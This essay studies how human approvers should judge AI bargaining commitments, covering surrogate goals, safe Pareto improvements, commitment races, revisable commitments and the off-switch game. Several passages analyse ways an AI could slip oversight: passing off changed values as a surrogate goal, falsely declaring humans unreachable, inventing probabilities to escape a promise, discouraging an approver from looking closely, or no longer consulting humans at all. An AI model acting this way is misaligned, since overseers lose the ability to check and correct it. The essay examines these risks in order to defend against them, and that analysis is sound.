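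In the meeting example, each side is guaranteed 1. In a dispute over territory worth 100, where each side would lose 50 in a war, each is guaranteed 0, the same as if it gave up the whole territory. This guarantee prevents the war's worst consequences, but the sides may still miss most of the possible gains. A more generous guarantee could backfire, because a side has less reason to concede if it expects more from a failed negotiation than from conceding.

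The result depends on several assumptions, which DiGiovanni's agenda proposes to relax or test. One is that the parties commit simultaneously. In practice, one side may announce its commitment early to influence the other. Unpublished work suggests that the main argument holds without this assumption, but DiGiovanni wants to check it more carefully. If the argument fails, an approver who waits to see what the other side does could lose the chance of an SPI. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* drops the assumption and lets an AI commit in stages. An AI could also close its communication channels temporarily to show a rival that an early commitment won't influence it.

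Another assumption is that parties who stay out of an SPI won't bargain harder against those who take part. If A offers a fallback only to counterparts who don't bargain harder, B would lose the fallback by doing so. But B may know only that A uses SPIs, and may demand more from anyone who does. Lukas Finnveden also found that the published method offers some fallbacks unconditionally, so a counterpart has little to lose by bargaining harder. *Update for readers*, a note on a summary of the result, accepts his criticism and suggests making the offer conditional, but without much confidence that this will work.

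The parties also have to check what each other's programs would have done in other circumstances. For example, A needs to know that B would have demanded 80% even if A had stayed out. The proof assumes that each party can read the other's code, but reading a large neural network's code may not show this. Surrogate goals might be easier to verify. If Bob gives his AI a surrogate goal and then lets it do all the bargaining, Alice may only need to check that he has done both, though it is an open question whether that would be enough.

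### Better than the default, but not necessarily best

Oesterheld has pointed out a gap in the justification for surrogate goals and SPIs. As DiGiovanni restates it, an SPI may make everyone better off than some default strategies would, but this doesn't explain why they should choose it over a third option. Bob's AI does better with a surrogate goal than without one, but Bob could also have told it to refuse every threat, and the comparison doesn't show that this would be worse. Such an SPI might pass the baseline version of the agreement rule and still fail the best-option version.

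One response is to adopt the surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitments, and only then consider a policy of refusal. DiGiovanni and colleagues try to avoid relying on a default by defining an SPI that works for any original program, including one that refuses every threat. The AI still refuses, but proposes a milder fallback if refusing leads to conflict. This answers Oesterheld's question only if each party also prefers to take part, which again requires the assumptions about beliefs and timing.

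### Tests on language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can act on a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios with help from GPT-4, each with an ordinary threat, an equally costly threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. They sampled 20 responses per scenario to estimate how often a model gave in. A method succeeded if the model gave in to the money-burning threat as often as it had originally given in to the ordinary one.

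The paper compares four methods. The simplest was a prompt explaining the surrogate goal. The second was fine-tuning GPT-3.5, done in April 2024 with 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing. In the third, the model detected a surrogate threat, translated it into an ordinary one, and then responded to the translation in a fresh context. Without the fresh context, the model might refuse because it knew nobody would be hurt. The fourth method added fine-tuning to the translation step.

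Fine-tuning and a three-step method worked about equally well, and much better than the simple prompt. The researchers also tested for side effects, partly with 1,216 scenarios in which a model could stop money from burning when nobody had made a threat. The three-step method had the fewest side effects, while fine-tuning and the simple prompt had strong ones in some models and on some tests. GPT-3.5 is far behind current models, so the ranking of methods may no longer hold.

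These experiments don't show whether a model left to itself would rule out SPIs by committing too early. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* mentions a brief report on its first tests of this, and a benchmark under construction for reasoning about SPIs. DiGiovanni's agenda lists the failures to test for. A model might endorse an irreversible demand, perhaps because a user asked for one, or fail to suggest an SPI when one would clearly help. It might also misunderstand the idea, or commit itself without looking into alternatives when it has the time and tools. The plan is to start with chat conversations and move on to negotiations between agents that delegate to subagents. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) adds a workflow and a rough account of which failures are clearly bad.

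DiGiovanni thinks clear failures may turn up in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts. But the agenda reports that, in informal experience up to April 2026, models mostly reasoned poorly about safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) at a conceptual level, even with a lot of background material. An approver therefore shouldn't rely on an AI's claim that its proposal is an SPI.

### What an approver could check

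A commitment is "safe" only relative to a particular set of original strategies, so the AI should state which set it means. The approver can then look for likely strategies outside that set. Some threateners, for example, will never have heard of surrogate goals. If Bob's AI responds to ordinary threats as it always did, he loses nothing when he meets such a threatener. But if Bob also made his AI less willing to give in to ordinary threats, in order to push Alice towards the surrogate, then meeting a threatener who ignores the surrogate goal could leave him worse off than before.

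She can test her own AI for inflated demands by running the same negotiation three times. In one run the other side takes part in the SPI, in another it declines, and in the third her AI is told from the start that the other side will decline. If her AI's demands differ between runs, the forecast that the SPI is safe may be wrong. She usually can't run this test on the other side's AI, so she would need its developer to publish comparable results or let an auditor run the test.

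For a surrogate goal, she should also check whether the AI adopts the goal before its demands are set. An AI that already has the goal stands to lose from the threats its demands provoke, so it has a reason to keep those demands moderate. Someone who sets the demands first and plans to add the goal later can make them reckless without losing anything themselves.

An SPI protects only the parties to it. For example, two companies that expect a price war could agree on a milder fallback that leaves both better off and their customers worse off. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) considers someone who has a stake in a game between two other people and can choose which game they play. It defines a "safe improvement" for any ranking of outcomes, including one that isn't based on the players' interests. An approver could use her own ranking, one that counts the customers'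 interests.

She should also ask how anyone would detect a breach. Few approvers can verify a program's code, but *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies SPIs based on promises whose breach others can observe afterwards. For example, a company could more easily check whether a rival had paid an agreed sum than what the rival's AI would have demanded in another negotiation.

The approver also needs to check requests that don't mention SPIs, because a commitment to demand 60% unconditionally could prevent an AI from adopting a fallback later. The approver could require every binding demand to leave room for a renegotiation clause, even if nobody has worked out the fallback yet. A rule against changing an AI's values without human approval could likewise block a surrogate goal if no human were available to approve it.

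## The costs of refusing and of waiting

Refusing a request isn't always safe if a ban on value changes can block a useful commitment. Yet under the agreement rule, an approver refuses whenever the theories disagree, on the assumption that refusing is safe. An approver who distrusts the arithmetic of the weighted sum can also wait until she knows more. Whether she should depends on what she could learn and what others do in the meantime.

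### What an answer would be worth

The case for waiting is clearest in MacAskill and colleagues' example of a $5 book from the future that proves which decision theory is correct. They stipulate that the reader will forget its contents right after making her choice, so she can't be buying it for fame or for the pleasure of knowing. Neither CDT nor EDT alone favours buying the book, so it is worth buying only for someone who is unsure which theory is correct.

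MacAskill and colleagues don't calculate what the book is worth, but the weighting rule implies a price. Without the book, a person follows the theory with the larger product of credence and stakes. She risks being wrong by the other theory's standard, and the book removes that risk:

Value of the answer = the smaller of C(CDT) × CDT's stakes and C(EDT) × EDT's stakes

In Moral Newcomb (without distant people), the products are 0.5 lives and 4.4 lives for someone with equal credence in the two theories. The book is therefore worth half a life, far more than its $5 price.

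Knowing which theory is correct is worth much less to the manager with the dataset contract. With 60% credence in CDT and 40% in EDT, multiplying each credence by the amount at stake under that theory gives $600 and $391,600. The manager should pay at most the smaller amount, $600, for the answer. If there were a 1% chance each year that philosophers would settle the dispute, waiting a year would be worth about $6. Waiting is worth more when a lot is at stake under both theories. If $400,000 were at stake under each and the manager had 50% credence in each, the answer would be worth $200,000.

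More strangely, the agreement rule is designed for caution but can forbid spending $5 to find out which theory is right. Suppose the manager uses the baseline version, with refusing the contract as the baseline, and considers buying the book and doing what it recommends. If EDT is correct, the manager signs and gains $979,000, less the $5. If CDT is correct, the manager refuses the contract and is $5 worse off than without the book. The purchase is therefore worse than the baseline under CDT, so the rule forbids it. A tolerance of $5 would fix this case.

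People might be able to leave decision theory to advanced AIs. Christiano argues for roughly this approach in *Indirect decision theory*. People would define the value of an action as how good they would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection, so they would not have to choose a theory now. The AI would then choose the action with the highest expected value under this definition. It would act sensibly even while unsure what the reflection would conclude.

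But the two approval standards were meant to solve the problem of how to act sensibly under uncertainty. An AI that averages over the verdicts people might reach is using something very like the weighted sum, and is just as sensitive to small credences and high stakes. Christiano also admits that a powerful AI may not work by scoring each possible action, and considers this the best reason to study decision theory today. The plan is most attractive for choices that people can reverse after they finish reflecting, which excludes most commitments.

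### Having no policy

Under Bewley's inertia assumption, a person keeps the status quo until an alternative is clearly better, but the status quo may change while she decides. Someone who can predict an AI will also predict what it does when its approver hasn't decided anything. If the AI would pay blackmail by default, a blackmailer has as much reason to threaten it as if the developer had chosen a policy of paying.

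In updateless theories, having no policy is not an option, because the AI will do something when the demand arrives. Under FDT, "not yet" is an output of the approver's decision procedure, just as "yes" and "no" are, and others can predict it and act on that prediction.

CDT gives the same verdict if the threatener hasn't yet made a prediction. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that a new threatener will examine the AI, see that it pays, and extort $1,000. A standing refusal would prevent this. Each month of delay costs an expected $50 under all three theories, so an approver should keep deliberating only if she expects another month of thought to be worth more than that.

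### Commitment races

Delay does more harm when the other side is also deciding what to commit to. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes agents who choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. They threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats unless they are worried enough about their reputation. Whoever commits first can therefore control much of what the others do, so each wants to commit as soon as possible.

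Who is "first" here depends on when agents learn of each other's commitments, not on when those commitments are made. Each agent gradually learns about the others while making its own choices, and it gives way to any commitment it learns of before making its own. If an AI with no commitment of its own works out on Tuesday that its rival will commit on Friday, it is already second. An approver who reads a thorough study of the rival before deciding might therefore lose the chance to commit first.

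The race also rewards AIs that commit before thinking. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each modify themselves to punish bullies but define bullying differently. One objects to any demand above the Nash bargaining solution. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. When they meet years later, their commitments force them into all-out war.

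For example, suppose two AIs must divide 100 units of computing power, and get nothing if they fight. A can use all 100, but B can use only 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 and B about 33, which is two thirds of what each could use. If A follows Kalai-Smorodinsky and B follows Nash, A demands 67 and B demands 50. Each judges that the other is demanding more than its fair share, although both are using standard definitions of a fair split.

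Kokotajlo argues that the pressure to commit early may push even an intelligent AI to commit before it is wise enough to foresee this problem and choose a better commitment. The agents would collectively gain from learning more before they commit, but each gains individually by committing a little sooner than the rest.

Another objection is that people rarely make brutal threats or fight ruinous battles today. Kokotajlo answers that an AI could bind itself by altering its own code, that its threats would be easier to believe, and that some AIs might be hard to retaliate against. Concern for reputation might also restrain them less than it restrains people. These are reasons to take the danger seriously, but they don't show how likely it is, and Kokotajlo isn't certain it is a big problem. He recalls resolving to be updateless when he first learned of the idea, and says he is now glad he couldn't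 actually commit to anything then.

### Two demands for 60%

DiGiovanni's example of two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource is a race in which neither side can see the other in time. To see what an approver should do, suppose the resource is worth 100 and the AIs get nothing if their demands clash. An AI that makes no binding demand accepts whatever its rival leaves, and two such AIs split the resource evenly. The payoffs are invented, and the approver receives:

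| | Rival has locked in 60% | Rival has made no binding demand |
|---|---|---|
| She approves the demand | 0 | 60 |
| She refuses | 40 | 50 |

Under CDT, approving is better if the chance that the rival has locked in its demand is below 20%. If the approver puts the chance at 10%, approving is worth 54 and refusing 49. The rival's approver may also use CDT and make the same estimate, in which case both approve and both get nothing.

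EDT can take account of this similarity. Suppose the rival locks in its demand 90% of the time if she approves hers and 10% of the time if she refuses. Under EDT, approving is then worth 6 and refusing 49. FDT also favors refusing if the similarity comes from a shared procedure. Refusing is a good answer here under either standard. The agreement rule therefore rejects the demand, and so does the weighted sum, unless her combined credence in EDT and FDT is below about 10%.

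Refusing is a much worse answer if the rival is waiting to see what she does. If she approves and the rival learns of it in time, the rival backs down and she gets 60. If she refuses, the rival locks in its own demand and she gets 40, so refusing leaves her 20 worse off under every theory. The same request can therefore be reckless or profitable depending on how long each side takes to check the other, so a memo should include that delay along with the size of the demand.

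Adding a promise to back down if the demands clash would avoid the war. In the invented case, a rival who exploited the promise by demanding 60% would leave the side that made it with 40, the same as it would get by refusing. The promise does better than refusing only against a rival who hasn't made a binding demand, since it then secures 60.

### When others know the approval rule

An approver who follows a fixed rule is easier to predict than one who decides case by case. There seems to be no published work on how a known approval rule would change what others offer or threaten, so the following cases are inferences from the definitions of the two standards.

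Both standards compare accepting a proposal with refusing it, which gives the other side a reason to make refusal worse for the approver. Suppose a supplier announces that it will cut deliveries, which would cost a factory 20, and then offers to restore them under a contract that costs the factory 15. Accepting is better than refusing by 5 under every theory, so the contract passes, even though it leaves the factory 15 worse off than before the announcement. A supplier who knows the rule can do this repeatedly.

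The approver could instead compare each contract with the situation before the supplier's announcement. The approver would then reject the contract, and a supplier who predicted this would have no reason to threaten. But if the supplier cut deliveries anyway, the factory would lose 20 instead of 15. This baseline has the same advantages and risks as a policy of never giving in to threats.

A known veto can also improve the terms on offer. Suppose helping a partner costs the approver 1 and is worth 10 to the partner, and EDT favours helping because the partner will probably do something similar in return. If everyone knows she acts on EDT alone, the partner has no need to pay her. If everyone knows CDT has a veto, the partner has to offer an enforceable payment of at least 1, which it can easily afford. A distant civilisation can't make such a payment, so in that case the veto only loses the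 deal.

Rivals could also try to make the theories disagree. As in Retro Blackmail, CDT may oppose a standing commitment to refuse threats once the threatener has studied a copy of the AI. A threatener who knows that the approver rejects all disputed commitments has a reason to steal a copy early, because the theft may stop the approver from accepting that commitment.

Keeping the rule secret would help with some of these problems, but a secret rule can't deter anyone. A better option may be a rule that stays useful when others know it. If a rival demands 60% of a resource and she considers 50% fair, she could accept 80% of the time and otherwise let the negotiation fail. The rival then expects 48%, less than the 50% it would get by asking for a fair share. If it makes the demand anyway, she expects 32%, instead of the 40% she would get by always accepting.

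The same policy would make the conflict between the two definitions of fairness less damaging. B could accept A's demand for 67 units slightly less than three quarters of the time. A would then get just under 50 units on average, and war would be avoided in most cases. But once the demand is fixed, CDT favours accepting every time, so an approver would need to commit to this policy beforehand, when the theories may still agree on it.

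### When nobody can be asked

A refusal by a human who has considered the request differs from a refusal by default because no human is available. In DiGiovanni's example, developers ban unapproved value changes to prevent misalignment, but a war then leaves nobody to approve a surrogate goal that the developers might have welcomed.

DiGiovanni suggests an exception for an AI that adopts a surrogate goal when it can't check in with humans, and thinks this would add very little risk of misalignment. That seems right if the AI applies the exception honestly. But an AI that wanted different values for other reasons could describe them as a surrogate goal, or decide too quickly that nobody was available. An enemy could also cut the AI's communications to trigger the exception. The developers could reduce these risks by writing the permitted goal themselves and requiring an outside check that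 contact has been lost, such as 30 days without a signed message. However, a check that takes this long would be too slow for a war that lasts an hour.

DiGiovanni's agenda cites a 2022 series by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, for its discussion of when consultation fails. An AI that is trying to do what its overseers want should check with them whenever it can, especially before doing anything irreversible. According to the series, such AIs could still start conflicts their overseers wouldn't endorse. For this to happen, an AI must lack some skill needed for cooperation or misunderstand its overseers' preferences, and consultation must also fail to catch the mistake.

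The series' standard for judging a conflict is what the overseer would have endorsed on reflection when the AI was deployed. Consent at the moment of decision doesn't show that the conflict meets this standard. Even an approver who is reached in time might sign a disastrous ultimatum because she has ten minutes to decide, or because she shares the AI's mistake about decision theory.

Some of this advice would take effect long before any request. Clifton and colleagues suggest a manual for overseers, which might include instructions to stop an AI from reasoning at all about certain subjects, such as distant superintelligences. In Kokotajlo's terms, an AI that hasn't learned of a commitment can't give way to it. Delaying such reasoning may have fewer drawbacks than delaying an answer, though the AI could miss opportunities to cooperate.

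### A delay before commitments bind

If races do harm because people commit before they can check each other, a compulsory delay might help. Under a proposal called the Boomerang protocol, everyone would make commitments through a shared system, such as a blockchain or an international body, that records when each one was published. Each commitment would become binding only after a fixed period, and its owner could withdraw it before then.

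Ending the delay would start another race if either side could prove early that it meant to go ahead. The protocol therefore has each side submit its final decision in a coded form that nobody can read until the period ends. Anyone who learns the decision sooner can cancel the commitment, so each side has a reason not to tell its rival. Only the side that published later may make its decision depend on the other's.

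In a game of chicken with a one-minute delay, Alice commits to dare one second after the start, and Bob does the same a second later without having seen her commitment. Without the protocol, they would crash and each would lose 100. Under the protocol, Bob can submit a sealed decision to withdraw his commitment if Alice keeps hers. She keeps it, he swerves, and she gets 10 while he gets −20.

Another rule lets Alice make her decision depend on a later offer from Bob. He could propose that they both stop and that he publicly declare her the winner and pay her 1. She would then get 11 and he would get −1, so both would do better.

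The two AIs that demanded 60% would also avoid their war. The one that published later could withdraw its demand and take 40%, and its approver would have the whole delay to consider the conflict. But the earlier side still gets more, so the AIs would race to publish first. An AI that had to ask before publishing would usually publish second. To avoid this, its approver would probably have to let it publish tentative commitments freely and review only whether to withdraw them, which would greatly change what human approval means.

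The hardest problem is getting everyone to use the system. A side that wants to bind itself immediately will look for another way to do it, so the shared system has to be much easier to use or more credible than the alternatives. Someone could announce a decision publicly and pay a trusted intermediary to encode and submit it, which would make the announcement believable before the delay ended. A ruthless agent that published second might also refuse to withdraw in order to frighten future opponents.

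The protocol would be easiest to adopt before anyone knows who will be fastest, because an agent with an established advantage has every reason to oppose it. The protocol does not help with private commitments or with distant parties who will never use it.

### Commitments that can be revised

A fixed delay does not help an AI that discovers its mistake years later. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) ask what a committed agent should do when it thinks of a possibility it had never considered. An updateless agent keeps to the policy that looked best at the start, which protects it from many threats. A LessWrong reference page, also titled *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, notes the drawback that such an agent in some senses "does not learn".

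In their example, Alice plays chicken against a driver who moves first and predicts her policy perfectly. She loses 10 if they crash, 1 if she swerves after the other driver dares, and nothing if she dares and the other driver swerves. The other driver will dare if her policy is to swerve in response, but will swerve if her policy is always to dare, so she commits to always daring.

The other driver then dares anyway. Alice now realises that some drivers might dare whatever they predict, which she hadn't considered. If *p* is the chance she should have given to such a driver at the start, her two policies were worth:

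Always dare: −10 × p

Swerve when dared: −1

A closed-minded agent sticks to the original plan and crashes into a reckless driver. An open-minded agent works out what *p* should have been and adopts the policy that would have been best from the beginning. If she decides on 50%, always daring was worth −5, so she swerves. If she decides on 5%, always daring was worth −0.5, so she still dares. She doesn't count the other driver's dare as evidence of recklessness, so a dare alone doesn't make her back down.

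Being open-minded can also protect an agent from exploitation. Suppose an AI that fears conflict commits early to accepting any offer above 20%, because it hasn't thought of sometimes rejecting unfair offers. A rival who learns of this commitment will offer 21%. An open-minded AI can switch to the better policy when it thinks of it.

But rivals can exploit open-mindedness too. If Alice would settle on 50%, an ordinary predictor can make her think of reckless drivers by daring, and she will swerve. She loses 1, while a stubborn driver would have lost nothing. Macé and colleagues show that no version of the idea can both always choose the policy that is best by the agent's improved view and always avoid this kind of exploitation. They consider a version that refuses to revise whenever revising would let a rival exploit it, but they think it gives up too much.

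The commitment race continues in another form, because a threatener can try to control what the agent becomes aware of. The agent is partly protected, since the threatener can succeed only by raising possibilities that the agent would have wanted to consider at the start. This protection is only as good as the probabilities the agent then assigns to those possibilities. Macé and colleagues leave open how to choose these probabilities, and aren't sure that any reasonable principles for doing so exist.

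An approver would have particular trouble here because an AI that wanted to escape an inconvenient promise could report a new possibility and give it a probability high enough to end the commitment. In Alice's case, a probability of 11% would do this, while 9% would keep it in force. The approver could require the AI to list every possibility it had considered when Alice signed, with a probability for each, and allow later revisions only for possibilities missing from the list. An AI that had given reckless drivers 2% could not then raise that figure to escape the promise, but it also could not correct the figure if its estimate had been careless.

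The AI might also want to become closed-minded later. Macé and colleagues point out that other agents may find a fixed policy easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment. An approver who has signed an open-minded policy should therefore expect a later request to remove the provision for changing it.

Open-mindedness of this kind lets an agent change its probabilities but not its decision theory. If the $5 book arrived a year after the manager signed a binding contract, it would not count as a reason to revise the contract. The manager could ask for a clause that reopened the contract once someone had settled the dispute between the theories. The contract would then have to name a judge to decide when the dispute was settled. Otherwise, a rival with a persuasive enough book could talk the AI out of its commitments.

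## Whether a human approver can supply the inputs

Anyone who applies either approval standard needs to know a lot of decision theory, as would a judge who had to decide when philosophers had settled the dispute. Both standards require each theory's verdict on the commitment, which depends on how well others can predict the approver and how closely their choices match hers. The weighted sum also requires a credence in each theory and the size of the gain or loss. The agreement rule avoids credences only if somebody has already decided which theories belong on the list.

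### Credences from divided experts

An approver with no view of her own could start from what philosophers think. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers Survey of professional philosophers, 39% accepted or leaned towards taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and 31% towards taking one. The rest were undecided or gave some other answer. But in a 2013 survey of more than a thousand users of LessWrong, an internet forum where much of the thinking behind FDT developed, one-boxing was about nine times as popular as two-boxing. That figure comes from a test question quoted in *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a research note on how reinforcement learning (RL), or training by reward, can change a language model's views.

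If the approver ignores everyone without an answer and uses the remaining shares as credences, the philosophers' answers would give her about 56% for CDT and 44% for the theories that favour one box, while the forum's would give her 10% and 90%. The difference doesn't matter for the dataset contract, because a credence of about 0.1% in the one-box theories is enough to justify signing. But the break-even credence rises in proportion to the cost of preparing the dataset. At $500,000 it would be 51%, so the manager would refuse based on the philosophers' figures and sign based on the forum's.

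Neither survey measures credences, though. A philosopher who is 95% sure of CDT but weights theories by their stakes would take one box in the usual version of the problem, so her answer would look the same as an EDT follower's. The one-boxers also include followers of FDT, who disagree with EDT about blackmail. An approver would learn more from a survey that used MacAskill's version with $10 at stake on each side and also included the termite letter.

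FDT is the hardest theory for an approver to assign a credence to. Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, which rejected it because it still had serious problems after a round of revisions. He published his report partly to explain why their account has little traction in academic philosophy, which he treats as a separate question from whether it is wrong. An approver who follows academic opinion will therefore give FDT a low credence without having learned much about its merits.

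When informed people are split, the approver has good reason not to be nearly certain of either side, and the Evidentialist's Wager requires no more than that. But the split doesn't help much in deciding whether her credence should be 30% or 60%. Counting the people on each side also overstates the evidence when they have learned from one another, for example by reading the same essays. The approver could first work out the break-even credence and then check whether the groups she takes seriously fall on both sides of it. If they do, her decision depends on whom she trusts, and she should name them in her written reasons.

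### Working out the verdicts

Working out the verdicts still takes practice, though they look easier because CDT and EDT each have a formula. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), for example, quotes a question about whether Alice, who is on her way to play Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, should buy and wear a sleep mask.

In a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are open, an agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) should pay to wear a mask that hides what is in them. If she can see the contents, she will take both boxes, and a good predictor will have foreseen this and left the second one empty. With the mask on, she would take only the second box, and the predictor would have filled it. A manager who had just learned the formula could easily miss that EDT recommends this, and a wrong verdict would count as much in the weighted sum as a correct one.

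### Estimating similarity and prediction

The formulas also need probabilities, and the obvious measure of similarity can mislead. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* scores how alike two AI agents are by how often they give the same answers to decision-theory questions. Two agents answering at random would match about 34% of the time, so a 60% match rate indicates less similarity than it seems to.

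The problem is worse for approvals. Suppose two companies' records show the same answer to 98% of requests. If each company approves 99% of everything and neither has anything to do with the other, they will match that often by chance:

0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 98.02%

EDT instead requires the difference between the second company's chance of signing when the first signs and its chance of signing when the first refuses. Here that difference is zero. To estimate it, someone would have to look at what the second company did when the first refused, which would happen only about ten times in a thousand requests.

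People may also credit an AI with predictive power it has never shown. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports experiments with a small-stakes Newcomb's problem, in which one box held a guaranteed dollar and the contents of the other depended on an earlier prediction. People were more likely to give up the dollar when an AI made the prediction than when a random system did. They believed the AI could predict them, whichever choice they made.

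In one of the experiments, which ran for five rounds, the AI predicted one box every time for about 100 people and both boxes every time for about 100 others. In the second group, one-boxing fell from round to round, so the AI's apparent accuracy rose even though it made the same forecast for every player.

Such a mistake can reverse EDT's recommendation. Suppose the transparent box holds $1,000 and the opaque box may hold $1 million. If the predictor is right 60% of the time, the expected value under EDT is $199,000 higher for taking only the opaque box, but if it is right only 50% of the time, taking both is better by $1,000. An approver who has watched an AI apparently predict her staff's behaviour for a month should ask whether it would have made the same forecasts about anybody.

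### Questions that no result can settle

Better records would improve these estimates for two companies in the same industry, but part of the difficulty with distant civilisations is that no record could help. What counts as a catastrophic mistake depends partly on decision theory, anthropics, the standards for rational belief and what it means to have made a decision, and nobody can check objectively whether a given view of these is correct.

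Two approvers who disagree about decision theory could watch the same acausal gift leave the company and never agree on whether it was wasted.

An AI's excellent forecasting record doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the AI reports a 21% chance that the leaders of some distant civilisation reason as it does. Its record is evidence that its methods work on questions that are eventually answered, but this one never will be, and whether to trust the same methods here is itself a dispute about rational belief. Asking more copies of the AI wouldn't help, because they would all give the same opinion.

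Deferring to an ideal judge shifts the problem to how that judge is defined. Suppose an AI binds itself to do whatever a perfectly wise version of itself would have wanted at the start, and defines "perfectly wise" using its current method of assigning probabilities. If it later concludes that this method was a mistake, the commitment still binds it to that method. The approver would have settled a question in epistemology, probably without realizing it.

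### What an error-prone approver adds

All these errors reduce the value of asking a human. The off-switch game (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) can be used to quantify that value. In the game, an AI can act, do nothing, or propose the action and let a human approve or reject it. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an assistant called Rob is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice.

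Rob believes the hotel is worth somewhere between −40 and 60 to Alice, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks and Alice always answers correctly, she approves 60% of the time, and in those cases the hotel is worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. If Rob is more confident that the hotel suits Alice and puts its value between −10 and 90, booking without asking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5.

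Now suppose Alice gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whether the hotel is good or bad for her. She then loses some of the good bookings and accepts some of the bad ones:

Less confident Rob: value of asking = 18 − 26ε

More confident Rob: value of asking = 40.5 − 41ε

| Alice's error rate | Asking, if booking alone is worth 10 | Asking, if booking alone is worth 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.0 | 40.5 |
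| 1% | 17.7 | 40.1 |
| 2% | 17.5 | 39.7 |
| 10% | 15.4 | 36.4 |
| 40% | 7.6 | 24.1 |

Neth calculates that the confident Rob does better to book without asking if Alice errs more than about 1.2% of the time. By the same method, the less confident Rob should keep asking until her error rate reaches about 31%. Neth worries that an AI too confident in its own plans will stop consulting anyone, even about a permanent change to the planet.

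The same calculations can help a company decide whether to have an approver, though Neth doesn't use them this way. Suppose every proposal went ahead. Let G be the average gain per proposal from the good ones, and L the average loss per proposal from the bad ones.

She does better than automatic approval if ε < L / (G + L)

She does better than automatic refusal if ε < G / (G + L)

Suppose nine in ten of an AI's proposed commitments gain 1 and the tenth loses 1,000, so that G is 0.9 and L is 100. Almost any approver does better than automatic approval, but to do better than refusing everything, she must err less than 0.9% of the time. Nobody should expect that accuracy on a question that splits philosophers 39 to 31. This is a better argument for refusing by default than a bare preference for the status quo. It applies only when bad commitments lose far more than good ones gain, and it is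 weaker for an approver who errs mostly by being too cautious.

Whether a disputed commitment is good depends on which decision theory is correct, so nobody can calculate Alice's error rate without first deciding that. The model leaves out this dependence because it treats her preferences as a fact and only her answer as something that can be wrong.

Neth also questions whether an AI will always want an answer. The case for asking resembles the statistician I. J. Good's theorem that free information never makes an expected-utility maximiser worse off in expectation. The theorem can fail under both CDT and EDT when acts are correlated with the state of the world, as in Newcomb's problem. Alice's sleep mask is an example of this failure. An AI that followed EDT could sincerely advise its approver not to look into a deal too closely, and she would have trouble telling this advice from an attempt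 to hide something.

*Humans Out of the Loop* (Himmelreich, 2026), a talk on AI governance, draws a more radical conclusion from human error. People using decision-support systems mistake hard cases for easy ones, so they ignore the AI's advice when it would help most. Himmelreich argues that people who recognise this should commit in advance to deferring to the AI, as Odysseus had himself tied to the mast.

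The diagnosis fits the dataset contract well. A manager who had never heard of EDT would see the $1,000 cost but miss the correlation, so she would think refusing was an easy decision. The remedy fits less well, because it needs evidence that the AI's advice is better, and there is no score to compare when the choice is between decision theories. A promise to defer is also a commitment, so the approver would have to judge it by one of the standards she was having trouble with.

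### What AI advisers do well

An adviser could still supply some of the inputs without making the decision. The best evidence comes from DTBench, a test of decision-theoretic reasoning that grew out of a 2024 dataset by Oesterheld, Cooper and coauthors. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the test has 537 handcrafted multiple-choice questions, most written by Oesterheld. Of these, 407 test capability and have correct answers. The other 130 probe attitudes, such as whether a model recommends one-boxing, and don't count towards the score.

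Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the capability questions correctly, compared with 40% for random guessing. An approver who wants to know what CDT or EDT recommends in a fully described case can therefore get a reliable answer from an AI, probably more reliable than her own.

A test question has to include everything its answer depends on, but a real request doesn't come with the probability that a rival has a copy of the AI's code. A model that can apply evidential decision theory (EDT) perfectly when given a correlation of 0.3 may still be unable to estimate whether 0.3 is right.

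The approver also needs someone to judge arguments, such as a memo's case for a high correlation. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, built a test of this skill, assuming that people can agree on an argument's quality even when they disagree about its conclusion. Experts read a short text and a critique of it, then rated the critique from 0 to 1 on several scales, including how central the point it attacked was to the text, how damaging it was and how much of it was correct. A short text and its critique took them 5 to 15 minutes.

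One of the texts presents an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because that premise only reports what somebody believes, and the moral content comes in with the second premise. Three experts gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, but Claude Opus 4, a leading model in 2025, gave it 0.9 and called it "excellent".

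That model is old now, and the dataset has since grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 texts. The dataset makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index. DTBench's capability questions make up 20%, and the last 20% measures consistency, for example whether a model rates "A and B" as more probable than A alone. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score in August 2026, at 73.6. Scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024. Cooper and colleagues estimate that the ceiling is about 91, because the experts' ratings are noisy, and they loosely expect models to approach the limit on rated arguments in about a year.

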